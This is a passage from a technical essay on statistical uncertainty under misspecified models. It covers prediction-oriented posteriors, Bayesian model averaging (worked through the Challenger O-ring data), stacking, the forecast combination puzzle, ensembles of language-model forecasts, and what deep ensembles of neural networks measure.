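$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid \theta)\big] + D(q \,\|\, \text{prior}).$$

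The first part is the average log loss of the individual parameter values, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. The sum over the data grows with $n$ and the penalty does not, so with enough data the best $q$ puts all its weight on the single parameter value with the lowest loss.

But the analyst forecasts with the average of all the members, and its loss on observation $i$ is $-\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}[p(y_i \mid \theta)]$. Jensen's inequality relates the two. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs, so

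$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[p(y_i \mid \theta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid \theta)\big].$$

Ordinary Bayes therefore minimizes an upper bound on the loss that matters for prediction.

The fair coin with two wrong candidates shows how large the gap can be. The candidates give heads probabilities of 80% and 20%, and each has an expected log loss of 0.916 nats per toss, so the average of their losses is 0.916 whatever weights the observer gives them. An equal mixture of the two forecasts heads with probability 50%, which is correct, and its loss is 0.693. Ordinary Bayesian updating ends up putting nearly all the weight on one candidate. A posterior that minimized the loss of the averaged forecast would keep the weights equal however many tosses there were.

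Masegosa developed an early version of this idea in *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019). The averaged forecast's loss is difficult to minimize directly, so Masegosa derived an upper bound that is tighter than the ordinary one. It subtracts a term that grows with the variance of the members' probabilities for the same observation. For the two coins at equal weights, the actual loss is 0.693, a refined form of the new bound is 0.786, the simpler form is 0.846, and the ordinary bound is 0.916. Minimizing the new bound favors a distribution whose members disagree, as long as their individual losses are not much worse.

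A prediction-oriented posterior minimizes the loss of the averaged forecast plus the same penalty as the ordinary posterior for moving away from the prior. As the data grow, it approaches the ordinary posterior if the model class is correct, but it can stay wide if the class is wrong.

White and colleagues tested prediction-oriented posteriors on models of physical systems. In one test they fitted a straight line to 40 noisy measurements of the curve $2x^p + 1$, with x between 0 and 2. As they raised p from near 1 to 2.5, the ordinary posterior moved but became no wider. The prediction-oriented posterior widened, and its forecasts still covered the measurements. It was also wider than the ordinary posterior when the line was nearly correct, so with few data some of the extra width does not come from misfit.

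White and colleagues could score the 40 measurements jointly, as one observation, or one at a time. The probability of the whole set, averaged over lines, can never exceed its probability under the single best line, so joint scoring does not by itself reward spread. It only penalizes spread less than ordinary Bayes does, which leaves the prior more influence. When they scored each measurement separately, the two parameters' variances summed to 1.956, compared with 0.435 under joint scoring. They warn that separate scoring ignores correlations between errors at different points, which could make forecasts beyond the data less reliable.

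Their other test used a contaminant moving through uneven ground, measured at 64 positions at a single time. The model left out the mixing that the uneven ground causes. The ordinary posterior concentrated on wrong values of the water's speed and the diffusion coefficient, and its forecasts missed much of the data. The prediction-oriented posterior's forecasts covered the data, and its parameters were much less biased, though some bias remained in the diffusion coefficient.

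The loss of the averaged forecast takes more computation to estimate than the ordinary loss. White and colleagues found that with 100 random parameter draws, the estimate could be wrong by about 600%, while the ordinary loss was wrong by at most about 20%. The estimate needed about 10,000 draws to converge, because the likelihood is nearly zero for most parameter values and very large for a few. Each draw requires a run of the physical model, so the method is impractical for slow simulations.

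SafeBayes averages the log losses of individual members, so it doesn't reward mixtures that no single member resembles, while prediction-oriented posteriors reward them fully. The choice depends on what the analyst needs. In the regression with easy points, the averaged forecast had an excellent log score but a poor squared error, so rewarding mixtures could make the squared error worse. For the fair coin, the mixture is exactly the right forecast, and picking one member would be a mistake.

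### Fitting every point exactly

Noise limits the loss of a wrong member on any one observation, so the loss can be very large when there is almost no noise. Low noise is common in science, where researchers often fit a fast "surrogate" model to the results of a slow simulation that gives nearly the same answer every time. Swinburne and Perez (2024) study this case in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*.

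If the noise has standard deviation ε and a parameter value misses a point by m, its log loss there is about m²/(2ε²). With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that is 5,000 nats. If just 1% of the parameter distribution is on values that fit the point, the averaged forecast loses only about 4.6 nats more than a forecast made entirely from such values. As ε approaches zero, the loss stays bounded only if the distribution includes some parameter values that fit each training point exactly. Swinburne and Perez call the set of values that fit a given point its "pointwise optimal parameter set". In a wrong class, no single parameter value belongs to all of these sets, so the distribution has to stay wide even with unlimited data.

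Many parameter values fit any given point, so for each one Swinburne and Perez take the value with the lowest loss over the whole data set. For models whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed functions, or features, there is a formula:

$$\theta_i = \theta^* + \frac{r_i}{h_i}\, A f_i .$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the ordinary least-squares fit, $r_i$ is its error at point $i$, and $f_i$ is the vector of feature values at that point. $A$ is the inverse of the average of $f f^\top$ over the data, and $h_i = f_i^\top A f_i$ is the leverage, which measures how unusual the point's inputs are.

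For example, the least-squares line for y = x² with x spread evenly between 0 and 1 is y = x − 1/6. If the line must match the curve at x = 0, the best fit is y = 0.75x. If it must match at x = 0.5, the best fit is y = x − 0.25, and at x = 1 it is y = 1.25x − 0.25. The slopes of such lines range from 0.75 to 1.25, and this range does not narrow with more data.

Swinburne and Perez first used these fits directly, but this underestimated the typical size of the errors. They then drew the smallest box around the fits, with sides along the directions in which the fits vary, and spread probability evenly inside it.

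They tested the method on interatomic potentials, which are formulas that give the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on each atom. The training data came from quantum-mechanical calculations.

| Test | Parameters | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | 1,596 | up to 129,853 training points, 10,000 held out | 2% of held-out points fell outside the predicted range with little data, 0.2% with 33 points per parameter |
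| Alloy of niobium, molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten | 120 | 43,250 forces, 121,248 held out | good match to the errors, slightly too few very large ones |

For tungsten, the method's predicted average error was 23% higher than the measured one, so the range achieved its coverage without being uselessly wide. The analysis took about 20 minutes on one processor core. The method also gave good results for a model that predicts the energies of about 50,000 small organic molecules from counts of small groups of bonded atoms. On a smaller problem, fitting a quadratic to a sine curve, the usual Bayesian range of three standard deviations missed many of the errors. A method based on Masegosa's bound became numerically unstable when the noise was small.

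These results strongly support the method in the conditions it was designed for, which are linear models, nearly noise-free data and many more data points than parameters. With substantial noise, fitting every point exactly would turn the noise into parameter uncertainty. Because the box must also include every fit, a single faulty simulation result could widen it for all predictions. Extending the method to neural networks is harder because there is no simple formula for the fit through each point.

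### Parameters that stand in for a wrong form

A critic could object that these wide distributions are a patch. The groundwater has one speed, and a distribution widened to make up for missing physics no longer describes what anybody believes about that speed. The patch may also work only where there are data, since the misfit at the observed inputs determines the distribution's width.

The x² example supports the second part of the objection. The lines that fit individual points between 0 and 1 give values between 1.5 and 2.25 at x = 2, but the true value is 4. Every model in the class is a straight line, so a spread of lines just wide enough to cover the curve within the range of the data misses most of the bend outside it. Adding an unknown discrepancy function to the model's output does not avoid this problem, because the data constrain that function only weakly outside their range.

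Swinburne and Perez accept that their method assumes no strong extrapolation. They reply that the range usually widens where training data are sparse, and they recommend checking how unusual each new input is before trusting it. In the example, the leverage is at most 4 between 0 and 1 but 28 at x = 2, so the check would flag x = 2, though it would not show that the error is more than 2.

They also give a reason for putting the uncertainty in the parameters. Physicists often want a quantity that depends on several predictions, such as the energy needed to create a defect in a crystal, which is the difference between the energies of two very similar arrangements of atoms. If the error in each energy has standard deviation 1 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.95, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Treating the errors as independent would give 1.41. Varying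 the parameters changes both energies together, so it accounts for this correlation, while separate error bars on each energy do not.

White and colleagues put part of the uncertainty into the governing equations. In the contaminant model, they added a mixing term with an uncertain strength and exponent, and estimated both along with the water's speed and the diffusion coefficient. The ordinary posterior was still too narrow, but the forecasts improved. The equations for flow and diffusion still apply at later times and other positions, so an error that enters through the mixing term can grow or fade according to those equations. If the estimated water speed absorbed the error instead, it would shift the whole plume by a distance that increases with time.

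This supports extrapolation better than a wide distribution over the parameters of a model known to be wrong, but it depends on having found the faulty assumption. If the contaminant also reacted with the soil, uncertainty about mixing would have to account for the reaction missing from the model, and the original objection would apply again.

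## Averaging over several model classes

An analyst who cannot tell which assumption is faulty can write down several model classes, fit each one and combine their forecasts. Bayesian model averaging does this with the rule that the coin observer applied to three types of coin. Each class $M_k$ starts with a prior probability, which the data D turn into a posterior probability, and the combined forecast is

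$$p(y \mid D) = \sum_k p(M_k \mid D)\, p(y \mid D, M_k), \qquad p(M_k \mid D) \propto p(M_k) \int p(D \mid \theta, M_k)\, p(\theta \mid M_k)\, d\theta.$$

The integral is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the class averaged over the prior for its parameters. When a class has many parameters, its prior covers many values that fit badly, so its marginal likelihood falls unless the extra parameters improve the fit enough to compensate.

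Write $\pi_k$ for the posterior probability of class k, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ for the mean and variance of its forecast, and $\mu$ for the combined mean. The law of total variance then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid D) = \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{within classes}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2}_{\text{between classes}}.$$

An analyst who picks one class and forgets the others sets the second sum to zero.

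### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986. Investigators traced the explosion to a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the six joints of this kind, and engineers had reason to think cold made the rings more likely to fail. The night before, engineers and managers debated whether to launch at the forecast temperature of 31 °F. None of the shuttle's 23 earlier flights had launched below 53 °F.

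Draper used the data available that night to estimate the probability that the main O-ring in a joint would erode at 31 °F. Six joints on each of 23 flights gave 138 yes-or-no observations. In 1989 Dalal and colleagues had analysed them with a single structure, a logistic regression on temperature. Draper gave six structures equal prior probabilities and obtained the following results.

| Structure | Posterior weight | Mean erosion probability at 31 °F | Variance |
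|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log link, temperature | 0.282 | 0.97 | 0.009 |
| Logit link, temperature | 0.286 | 0.90 | 0.023 |
| Probit link, temperature | 0.300 | 0.85 | 0.033 |
| Logit link, temperature and test pressure | 0.064 | 0.88 | 0.031 |
| Logit link, temperature and its square | 0.063 | 0.54 | 0.204 |
| No temperature effect | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

The five structures that include temperature fit the data almost identically over the range of temperatures flown, but their mean probabilities at 31 °F vary from 0.54 to 0.97. The combined mean is 0.88. Of the total variance of 0.0473, 0.0338 is within structures and 0.0135 (about 30%) is between them. The total is more than twice the variance under the logit model with temperature alone. The 90% interval is 0.33 to 1, compared with 0.5 to 1 in the analysis by Dalal and colleagues.

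Most of the difference in weight between the larger and smaller logit models comes from the penalty in Draper's approximation to the marginal likelihood, which multiplies a model's weight by $\sqrt{2\pi/138} \approx 0.21$ for each extra parameter. Adding test pressure to the temperature model lowers the weight from 0.286 to 0.064, a factor of 0.22, so pressure barely improved the fit. The same is true of squared temperature, so the flights gave almost no evidence for or against a curved relationship.

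This matters because the curved structure, with only 6% of the weight, contributes 0.0129 to the variance within structures and 0.0073 to the variance between them, over 40% of the total (calculated from Draper's figures). Draper found, however, that doubling or halving any structure's prior probability led to similar conclusions. Averaging also left the practical conclusion unchanged, because the single-structure analysis had already shown that the launch was too risky.

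Dustin and Clarke (2022), in *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance*, warn that the relative sizes of the terms into which predictive variance is split are very sensitive to which modelling choices the analyst includes.

### Whether the truth is on the list

A posterior weight of 0.286 is the probability that a structure is the true one, assuming that one of the six is true. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three situations in a 1994 textbook, according to whether this assumption holds. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define them in this way:

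- **M-closed:** the true process is one of the candidates, though nobody knows which.
- **M-complete:** the analyst has a model that represents the truth as well as anyone can, but leaves it off the list because it is too hard to compute with or to explain.
- **M-open:** the true process is not on the list, and the analyst cannot write it down for lack of time, knowledge or computing power.

In the M-complete case, the analyst can measure how far each candidate is from the fuller model. Yao and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Li and Dunson that uses a flexible reference model, such as a Gaussian process, and gives less weight to candidates farther from it. In the M-open case, the analyst has no reference model and can judge the candidates only by how well they predict data.

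The boundary between M-complete and M-open is disputed. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation*, a 2026 paper on data that vary over space and time, tests its method on simulated data with nine randomly drawn candidate models. The true model belongs to the same family as the candidates but is not among them. This setting could be called M-complete, since whoever runs a simulation knows the true model. The paper still calls it M-open because its method never uses a reference model, so the label depends on how the analyst works rather than on whether anyone knows the true model.

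### Why the weights end up on one model

Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, but the only candidates are a 30% coin and an 80% coin, with equal prior probabilities. Each head multiplies the odds for the 30% coin by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. A head and a tail together multiply them by 1.3125. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds for the 30% coin are $1.3125^{50}$, or about 800,000 to 1.

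In this example, more data make the forecast worse. Before any tosses, the average of the two candidates, 0.30 and 0.80, gives heads a probability of 0.55. After ten tosses with five heads, the odds favor the 0.30 candidate by only 3.9 to 1, and the forecast is 0.40. After 100 tosses the forecast is 0.30, which is 20 percentage points below the true probability of 0.50.

As with the 60% coin earlier, the log odds grow on average by the difference between the two candidates' KL divergences from the truth, here 0.136 nats per toss. A difference of 0.01 nats per observation gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 after 1,000 observations. If one candidate is true, its divergence is zero, and the analyst wants the posterior to concentrate on it.

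*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents this overconfidence in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures of fit showed no large differences between the models. Non-Bayesian methods can have the same problem. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, explains that it affects every scheme that adds up a separate score for each model and exponentiates the total, including the common weights based on Akaike's information criterion (AIC).

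When every candidate model is wrong, averaging does not always find the best one. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a 2007 result by Grünwald and Langford for a classification problem with infinitely many parameters. In that problem, the posterior keeps most of its probability on bad models forever, although the specific bad model keeps changing.

Two other features of the weights can mislead an analyst:

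- **The width of the priors.** Suppose that a parameter's estimate is likely to be between −1 and 1, and its prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with a scale of 10. Yao and colleagues point out that widening the scale to 100 hardly changes the fitted model but divides its posterior probability by roughly 10. The wider prior puts about a tenth as much probability where the data point.
- **Duplicate models.** In a test with 15 observations, Yao and colleagues added more and more copies of one candidate to the list. Averaging with equal priors gave that candidate more weight each time, and its predictions got worse.

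### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast score best on data the models have not seen. David Wolpert proposed it in 1992, and for a long time analysts mostly used it to combine single-number predictions. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions.

1. Leave out observation i, fit each model to the rest, and record the probability (or density) $p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$ that it gives to the observation left out.
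2. Repeat this for every observation, which gives a table with n rows and K columns.
3. Find the weights, none negative and all adding up to 1, that maximize
$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k).$$
4. Fit every model to all the data and average their forecasts with these weights.

The sum over models is inside the logarithm, so stacking scores the mixture and not the individual models. For the fair coin, the best mixture forecasts 0.5, which requires weights of 0.6 on the 30% coin and 0.4 on the 80% coin. Its expected log loss is 0.693 nats per toss, compared with 0.780 for the 30% coin that Bayesian averaging selects. These weights don't depend on the number of tosses, as long as half are heads.

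Scoring each observation with models fit without it prevents the most flexible model from scoring best by fitting noise. Doing this exactly would mean fitting each model once per observation. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight draws from its posterior, giving a draw θ the weight $1/p(y_i \mid \theta)$ to remove the influence of observation i. Because a few draws can get very large weights, they smooth the largest fifth of the weights. If a diagnostic shows that the approximation is unreliable for an observation, they refit the model without that observation.

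In a second example from their paper, the data come from a Gaussian with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the candidates are eight Gaussians with variance 1 and integer means from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging ends up on the candidate with mean 3, whose KL divergence from the truth is 0.08 nats. A mixture with weights of 0.6 on mean 3 and 0.4 on mean 4 reduces the divergence to about 0.01. The divergence cannot reach zero because this mixture has a variance of 1.24 instead of 1. Yoo (2018) stresses in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that a weighted average of distributions cannot reproduce a truth that arises in some other way, for example by adding up several effects.

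The example also shows why stacking whole distributions is better than stacking averages. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the means 3 and 4 give an average of 3.4, but so do weights of about 0.77 and 0.23 on the means 2 and 8. The second combination has the right average but a badly wrong shape, with two separate peaks.

Yao and colleagues also compared the methods in two simulations in which the outcome depended weakly on each of 15 inputs.

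| Candidates | Result |
|---|---|
| 15 regressions with one input each, all wrong | Stacking predicted best. Bayesian averaging beat picking one model, but its advantage disappeared as the sample grew |
| 15 regressions with the first 1, 2, 3, … 15 inputs, the last one true | With enough data almost every method put its weight on the true model, but Bayesian averaging did not |

The second result is surprising because this is the M-closed case, where Bayesian averaging is supposed to be optimal. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the wide priors on the coefficients. Bayesian averaging is optimal on average over cases drawn from the prior, and a wide prior chosen for convenience may not describe the case at hand. Stacking's weights were unstable with very small samples, and Yao and colleagues found the leave-one-out approximation poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

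Even so, Yao and colleagues would prefer to build one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, as Draper's continuous expansion does, and they recommend stacking when this takes too much work. Prediction-oriented posteriors are similar to stacking, but they spread weight over all the parameter values of one class instead of a short list of models. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) say the weight on a parameter value is proportional to the fraction of the data that it describes best. They show that the resulting forecasts approach the best possible average of the class's members. However, an analyst cannot update such a posterior with one new observation, as Bayes' rule allows, and has to recompute it from all the data.

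### Left-out data and future data

Stacking uses the left-out observations as a stand-in for future cases, so its weights are reliable only to the extent that the two are similar. If the coin's true rate later moved from 0.5 to 0.3, stacking would still forecast 0.5, while Bayesian averaging, which had wrongly selected the 30% coin, would be right by chance.

Stacking would not have resolved the Challenger problem either. It would have scored the six structures on flights at 53 °F or above, where five of them gave nearly the same forecasts. Small differences in fit would have determined the weights, even though the structures disagreed widely at 31 °F.

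*Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (2025) lets the weights change with the input, so that a model can count for more where it predicts better. This helps when different models predict well in different regions and each region has data. There were no data at 31 °F, so any weights for that temperature would have had to come from assumptions.

When data are collected over time, leaving out one observation in the middle lets the models learn from later observations. To avoid this, Draper suggested choosing several past dates, treating each as the present, forecasting what came next, and adjusting the prior weights until the uncertainty bands match the forecast errors. This works as long as the future differs from the past no more than the recent past differed from the earlier past.

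### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists who combine forecasts have repeatedly found that a simple average predicts better than a combination with carefully estimated weights. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, the best-performing combinations in their comparison often adapted little or not at all to the data.

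Errors in estimating the weights explain much of the puzzle. Suppose that two forecasts are right on average, and their errors have variances of 1 and 1.2 and a covariance of 0.9. With weight w on the first forecast, the combination has an error variance of

$$w^2 + 1.2\,(1-w)^2 + 1.8\,w(1-w).$$

The best weight is 0.75, which gives an expected squared error of 0.975. Equal weights give 1.000, so weighting the forecasts correctly can reduce the error by at most 0.025. Estimating w by least squares from n past errors adds about 0.975/n, by the same rule $\sigma^2 d/n$ as for any other parameter. The estimated weights therefore beat equal weights only after about 39 past forecasts, or almost ten years of quarterly data. Combining ten forecasts requires estimating nine weights, and if the possible gain were still 0.025, the estimated weights would need about 350 past forecasts to beat equal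 weights.

Equal weights are in effect a wrong model class with no parameters. They predict better than estimated weights for the same reason that a more wrong class can predict better when data are scarce. Smith and Wallis gave this explanation in 2009 for cases where the best weights are close to equal. *Forecast combinations*, a 2022 review of over 50 years of research, adds a 2011 result by Graham Elliott that the possible gain from unequal weights is often too small to offset the error from estimating them. *From Many Models, One* (2025) cites later work by Elliott and Liao, which found that under realistic assumptions about the forecast errors, the gain can be small even before counting estimation error.

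Methods that aim for the best weights may also do worse than a simple average when conditions change over time, because the weights that suited the old conditions no longer suit the new ones. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that Hendry and Clements found this for cases in which all the models are misspecified and their inputs shift abruptly.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, instead blame the usual way of producing and testing combinations. They show that it gives statistical tests little power to detect a real advantage over the simple average, and that more efficient estimation avoids the problem where feasible. This would explain why studies fail to find an advantage, but not why estimated weights are sometimes clearly worse than the simple average.

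In some cases, equal weights are optimal. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that if all the forecasts have the same expected score, the best weights are those that maximize the expected disagreement among them. Under a further condition, those weights are equal. The reasoning is the same as for the ten oil forecasts, where more spread makes the average forecast better if the average individual error stays the same.

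Vassend tried to get the advantages of stacking without its weakness in small samples. The method first estimates each model's optimism, meaning how much better the model scores on its training data than on new data. It then computes weights that give the mixture a good score on the training data but stay fairly close to starting weights that favour the less optimistic models. Vassend combined six standard machine learning methods this way on twelve public data sets. The table gives the average log loss on held-out data, where lower is better.

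| Data set | Observations | Vassend's method | Stacking | Exponentiated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.272 |
| Fertility | 99 | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| German credit | 999 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.495 |
| Income | 30,161 | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| Average of all twelve | | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.344 |

Stacking does worst of the three on the two smallest data sets, and exponentiated scores do worst on the two larger ones shown, as expected from the theory. But the average differences are small, and Vassend's comparison did not include a simple average of the six methods, which, given the forecasting results, would have been the hardest to beat on 65 observations.

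### Models written by language models and forecasts made by them

Language models can now write the candidate models. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, gave a language model a description of a prediction problem and had it write 250 statistical models as computer programs. They fitted the programs that ran to the expected yearly losses from natural hazards in 20 US counties. One would not expect these candidates to include the true model.

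| Hazard | Largest weight, Bayesian averaging | Largest weights, stacking | Held-out score, averaging | Held-out score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Bayesian averaging put almost all its weight on one program in each case, even with only 20 observations. Stacking spread the weight but predicted no better on ten held-out counties. For hurricanes, stacking gave almost no weight to the program that had received all of it under averaging, yet the scores differed by only 0.016. A program could therefore receive a weight of 1.000 without predicting noticeably better than the others. Bhide and colleagues think the spread-out weights represent model uncertainty more faithfully, but they acknowledge that their experiments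 do not show that the weights measure the true uncertainty. Their view is plausible, but ten counties are too few to test it.

Estimated weights did much better in a study with far more data. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 70 language models' forecasts of real events, such as whether a price would rise by a given date. They sorted the models into 16 groups, each with over 1,000 questions that all its members had answered, and tested whether two weaker models combined could match the best model in their group. With estimated weights, 28.1% of 1,121 pairs did, compared with 6.2% with equal weights.

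This fits the calculation above, because two weights estimated from at least 500 questions have very little estimation error. The design also favoured learned weights, because Peng and colleagues split the questions at random into training and test halves, which therefore covered the same period and the same kinds of event. A forecaster who learns weights on last year's questions and applies them to next year's can't count on that similarity. The learned weights also did not have to add up to 1, so they could correct a pair of models whose probabilities were generally too high or too low. Peng and colleagues report that this correction alone does not generally explain the gains.

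Adding more models helped little. At least one combination succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups with pairs of models, 12 with sets of three, and 11 with sets of four and of five.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds that the weights its combination methods learn depend more on how uncorrelated a model's errors are with the others' than on how accurate the model is. Some weak models get negative weights. In the example with two forecasts, the less accurate one gets a weight of 0.25 when the covariance is 0.9. If the covariance were 1.05, its best weight would be −0.5 and the better forecast's would be 1.5, because the two would share so much error that subtracting part of the worse forecast cancels some of the error in the better one. Such weights depend on a difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small change in the covariance of the errors can make them badly wrong.

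## What ensembles of neural networks measure

The members of a deep ensemble share one design and one data set, unlike the models combined in the previous section, which people designed differently. The ensemble's members differ only because of randomness in training, and their predictions are weighted equally. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the method in 2017. It became a common way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty because approximating a full posterior over the network's weights is difficult.

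### Reading disagreement as uncertainty

If the outcome is a number, network s in an ensemble typically gives a mean $f_s(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_s^2(x)$ for each input. With S networks whose means average $\bar f(x)$, the law of total variance splits the variance of the pooled forecast into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \sigma_s^2(x)}_{\text{read as noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \big(f_s(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{read as epistemic}}.$$

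For yes-or-no and other categorical outcomes, the usual version replaces variance with entropy, which measures how spread out a forecast is. Suppose two networks give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. Their forecasts have entropies of 0.693 and 0.611 nats, which average 0.652. The averaged forecast of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.673. The difference, 0.021 nats, counts as epistemic uncertainty, and the average entropy of 0.652 counts as noise. If both networks had given 0.6, the epistemic part would be zero.

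Disagreement between retrained copies of a network depends on how much randomness the training procedure contains, which need not match how weakly the data constrain the parameters. This is a problem for the argument that disagreement measures parameter uncertainty because the networks are samples from a posterior. For example, least-squares lines fitted to the same data would be identical, so an ensemble of them would have zero disagreement with five data points or five million. A posterior would be wide with five points and narrow with five million.

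Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much uncertainty an ensemble misses when all its networks are trained on the same data set. They imitated drawing new samples by randomly reweighting the training examples, and trained an ensemble on each reweighted data set. Differences between networks within an ensemble come from the randomness of training, while differences between the ensembles' average forecasts come from the sample.

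| Task | Training examples | Sample part, relative to training part | Ordinary ensemble's disagreement, relative to training part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, 2 classes | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News articles, 4 topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Training randomness was the larger of the two parts in every task, and an ordinary deep ensemble captured most of it. By these ratios, the ensemble's disagreement equaled about 88% of the two parts combined for the 10-class photographs, but only about half for the skin lesions.

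Jain and Bates suggest that developers who want to reduce uncertainty may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. This advice applies only to the variation between networks. Their theory assumes that the model class contains the truth, so an error that every network makes does not appear in either part of the uncertainty.

### Errors that every member makes

The networks in a deep ensemble differ in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. They share the same size, training data and regularization, so any error caused by these appears in every network. In the taxonomy used earlier, the ensemble measures only procedural variance.

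Jiménez and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the rapidly oscillating curve described earlier,

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = x^4.$$

The curve completes about six oscillations between x = 0 and x = 0.1, where there is almost no noise. Above x = 0.4 it is smooth but the noise is larger. At small x, an ensemble of regularized networks missed the true curve, greatly overestimated the noise, and had low epistemic uncertainty.

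Each network estimates the noise level along with the mean, so its noise estimate includes its misfit, as happened with the straight line through the sine curve. At x = 0.1 the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. A network whose mean is off by 0.5 gets its best log score by predicting a standard deviation of about 0.5, fifty times too large. If all the networks miss in the same direction by about the same amount, their means hardly differ.

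As in the sine example, the total uncertainty can still be about right, but dividing it wrongly between noise and epistemic uncertainty affects what a developer does next. High estimated noise and low epistemic uncertainty at small x suggest that more data or a better network would not help there, when either would. Jiménez and colleagues found the same overestimate of noise with other common methods and on a real data set. They recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

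### The visible and invisible parts of the error

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the shared and unshared errors of an ensemble into one equation. Let $\bar R$ be the average expected log loss of the members, $R_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of their pooled forecast, and $R(h_0)$ the irreducible noise. Adding and subtracting $R_{\text{pool}}$ gives

$$\underbrace{\bar R - R(h_0)}_{\text{members' average excess loss}} = \underbrace{\bar R - R_{\text{pool}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{R_{\text{pool}} - R(h_0)}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

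The visible part is the loss that pooling recovers. The invisible part is the excess loss that remains after pooling.

The visible part is especially simple for a geometric pool, which averages the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

$$q_{\text{pool}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_s q_s(y)^{1/S}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \prod_s q_s(y)^{1/S}.$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

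$$-\log q_{\text{pool}}(y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \big(-\log q_s(y)\big) + \log Z.$$

The pool's loss on any outcome is therefore the members' average loss plus log Z. Since a geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary average, Z is at most 1 and log Z is never positive. For a given input, the visible part is −log Z, which can be computed from the forecasts alone, like the spread of the ten oil forecasts.

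Take an event with a true probability of 0.8 and two networks that give it 0.5 and 0.7. The geometric means of their probabilities are √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.592 for the event and √(0.5 × 0.3) = 0.387 against it, so Z = 0.979 and the pool's forecast is 0.592/0.979 = 0.604. The excess losses, in nats, are:

| Forecast | Excess loss if the true probability is 0.8 | Excess loss if it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
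| Network at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.020 |
| Network at 0.7 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Average of the two networks | 0.109 | 0.021 |
| Pool at 0.604 | 0.088 | less than 0.001 |
| Visible part | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The two networks disagree by the same amount whether the truth is 0.6 or 0.8. Their disagreement accounts for nearly all their excess loss if the truth is 0.6, but only about a fifth if it is 0.8, because both networks' predictions are then too low.

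The visible and invisible parts do not correspond to parameter uncertainty and model-form uncertainty. A pool can fall outside its members' model class, so pooling can remove error that comes from model form. In the fair coin example, with candidates at 80% and 20%, the geometric pool forecasts 50%, so all of the candidates' error is visible even though it all comes from the model class. The invisible part can also include parameter error, because all members are trained on the same data set and share the errors caused by its chance features. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues link the invisible part mainly to limited model size, but acknowledge that it also includes shared limitations of data and optimization.

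### Disagreement as language models grow

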